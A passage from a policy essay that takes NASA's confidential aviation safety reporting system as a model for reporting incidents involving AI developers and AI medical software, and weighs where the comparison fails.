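On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received about two million reports. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards, and add selected reports to a public database.

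Pilots receive limited immunity in return. If they report within ten days of breaking a rule, the FAA will normally waive the fine or suspension, though it can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it doesn't apply to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It also doesn't protect pilots from private lawsuits. The waiver still gives pilots a good reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

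Three differences weaken the comparison with AI developers. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name could have come from almost any of them. When LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* examined California's law in January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known "large" frontier developer, a category for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Removing the name from a report about such a company would have hidden little. NASA can also publish accounts of pilots' mistakes with little fear that someone will copy them, whereas a public account of the fraud ring's technique could serve as instructions. Finally, the immunity protects individuals who make honest mistakes, and extending it to companies could let them escape responsibility for risks they knowingly accepted.

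Aviation is a better example for the doctors and software companies that use AI models. The missing allergy was an accident, many clinics could report similar errors, and publishing them would not help criminals. A neutral body could take reports from doctors in confidence, remove the patients' details, and notice that six products with the same fault all ran on the same model. It could then tell the developer what kind of file causes the error without naming the clinics or the doctors. Each report would have to include the model's name and version, which the software company would have to supply because doctors often don't know them.
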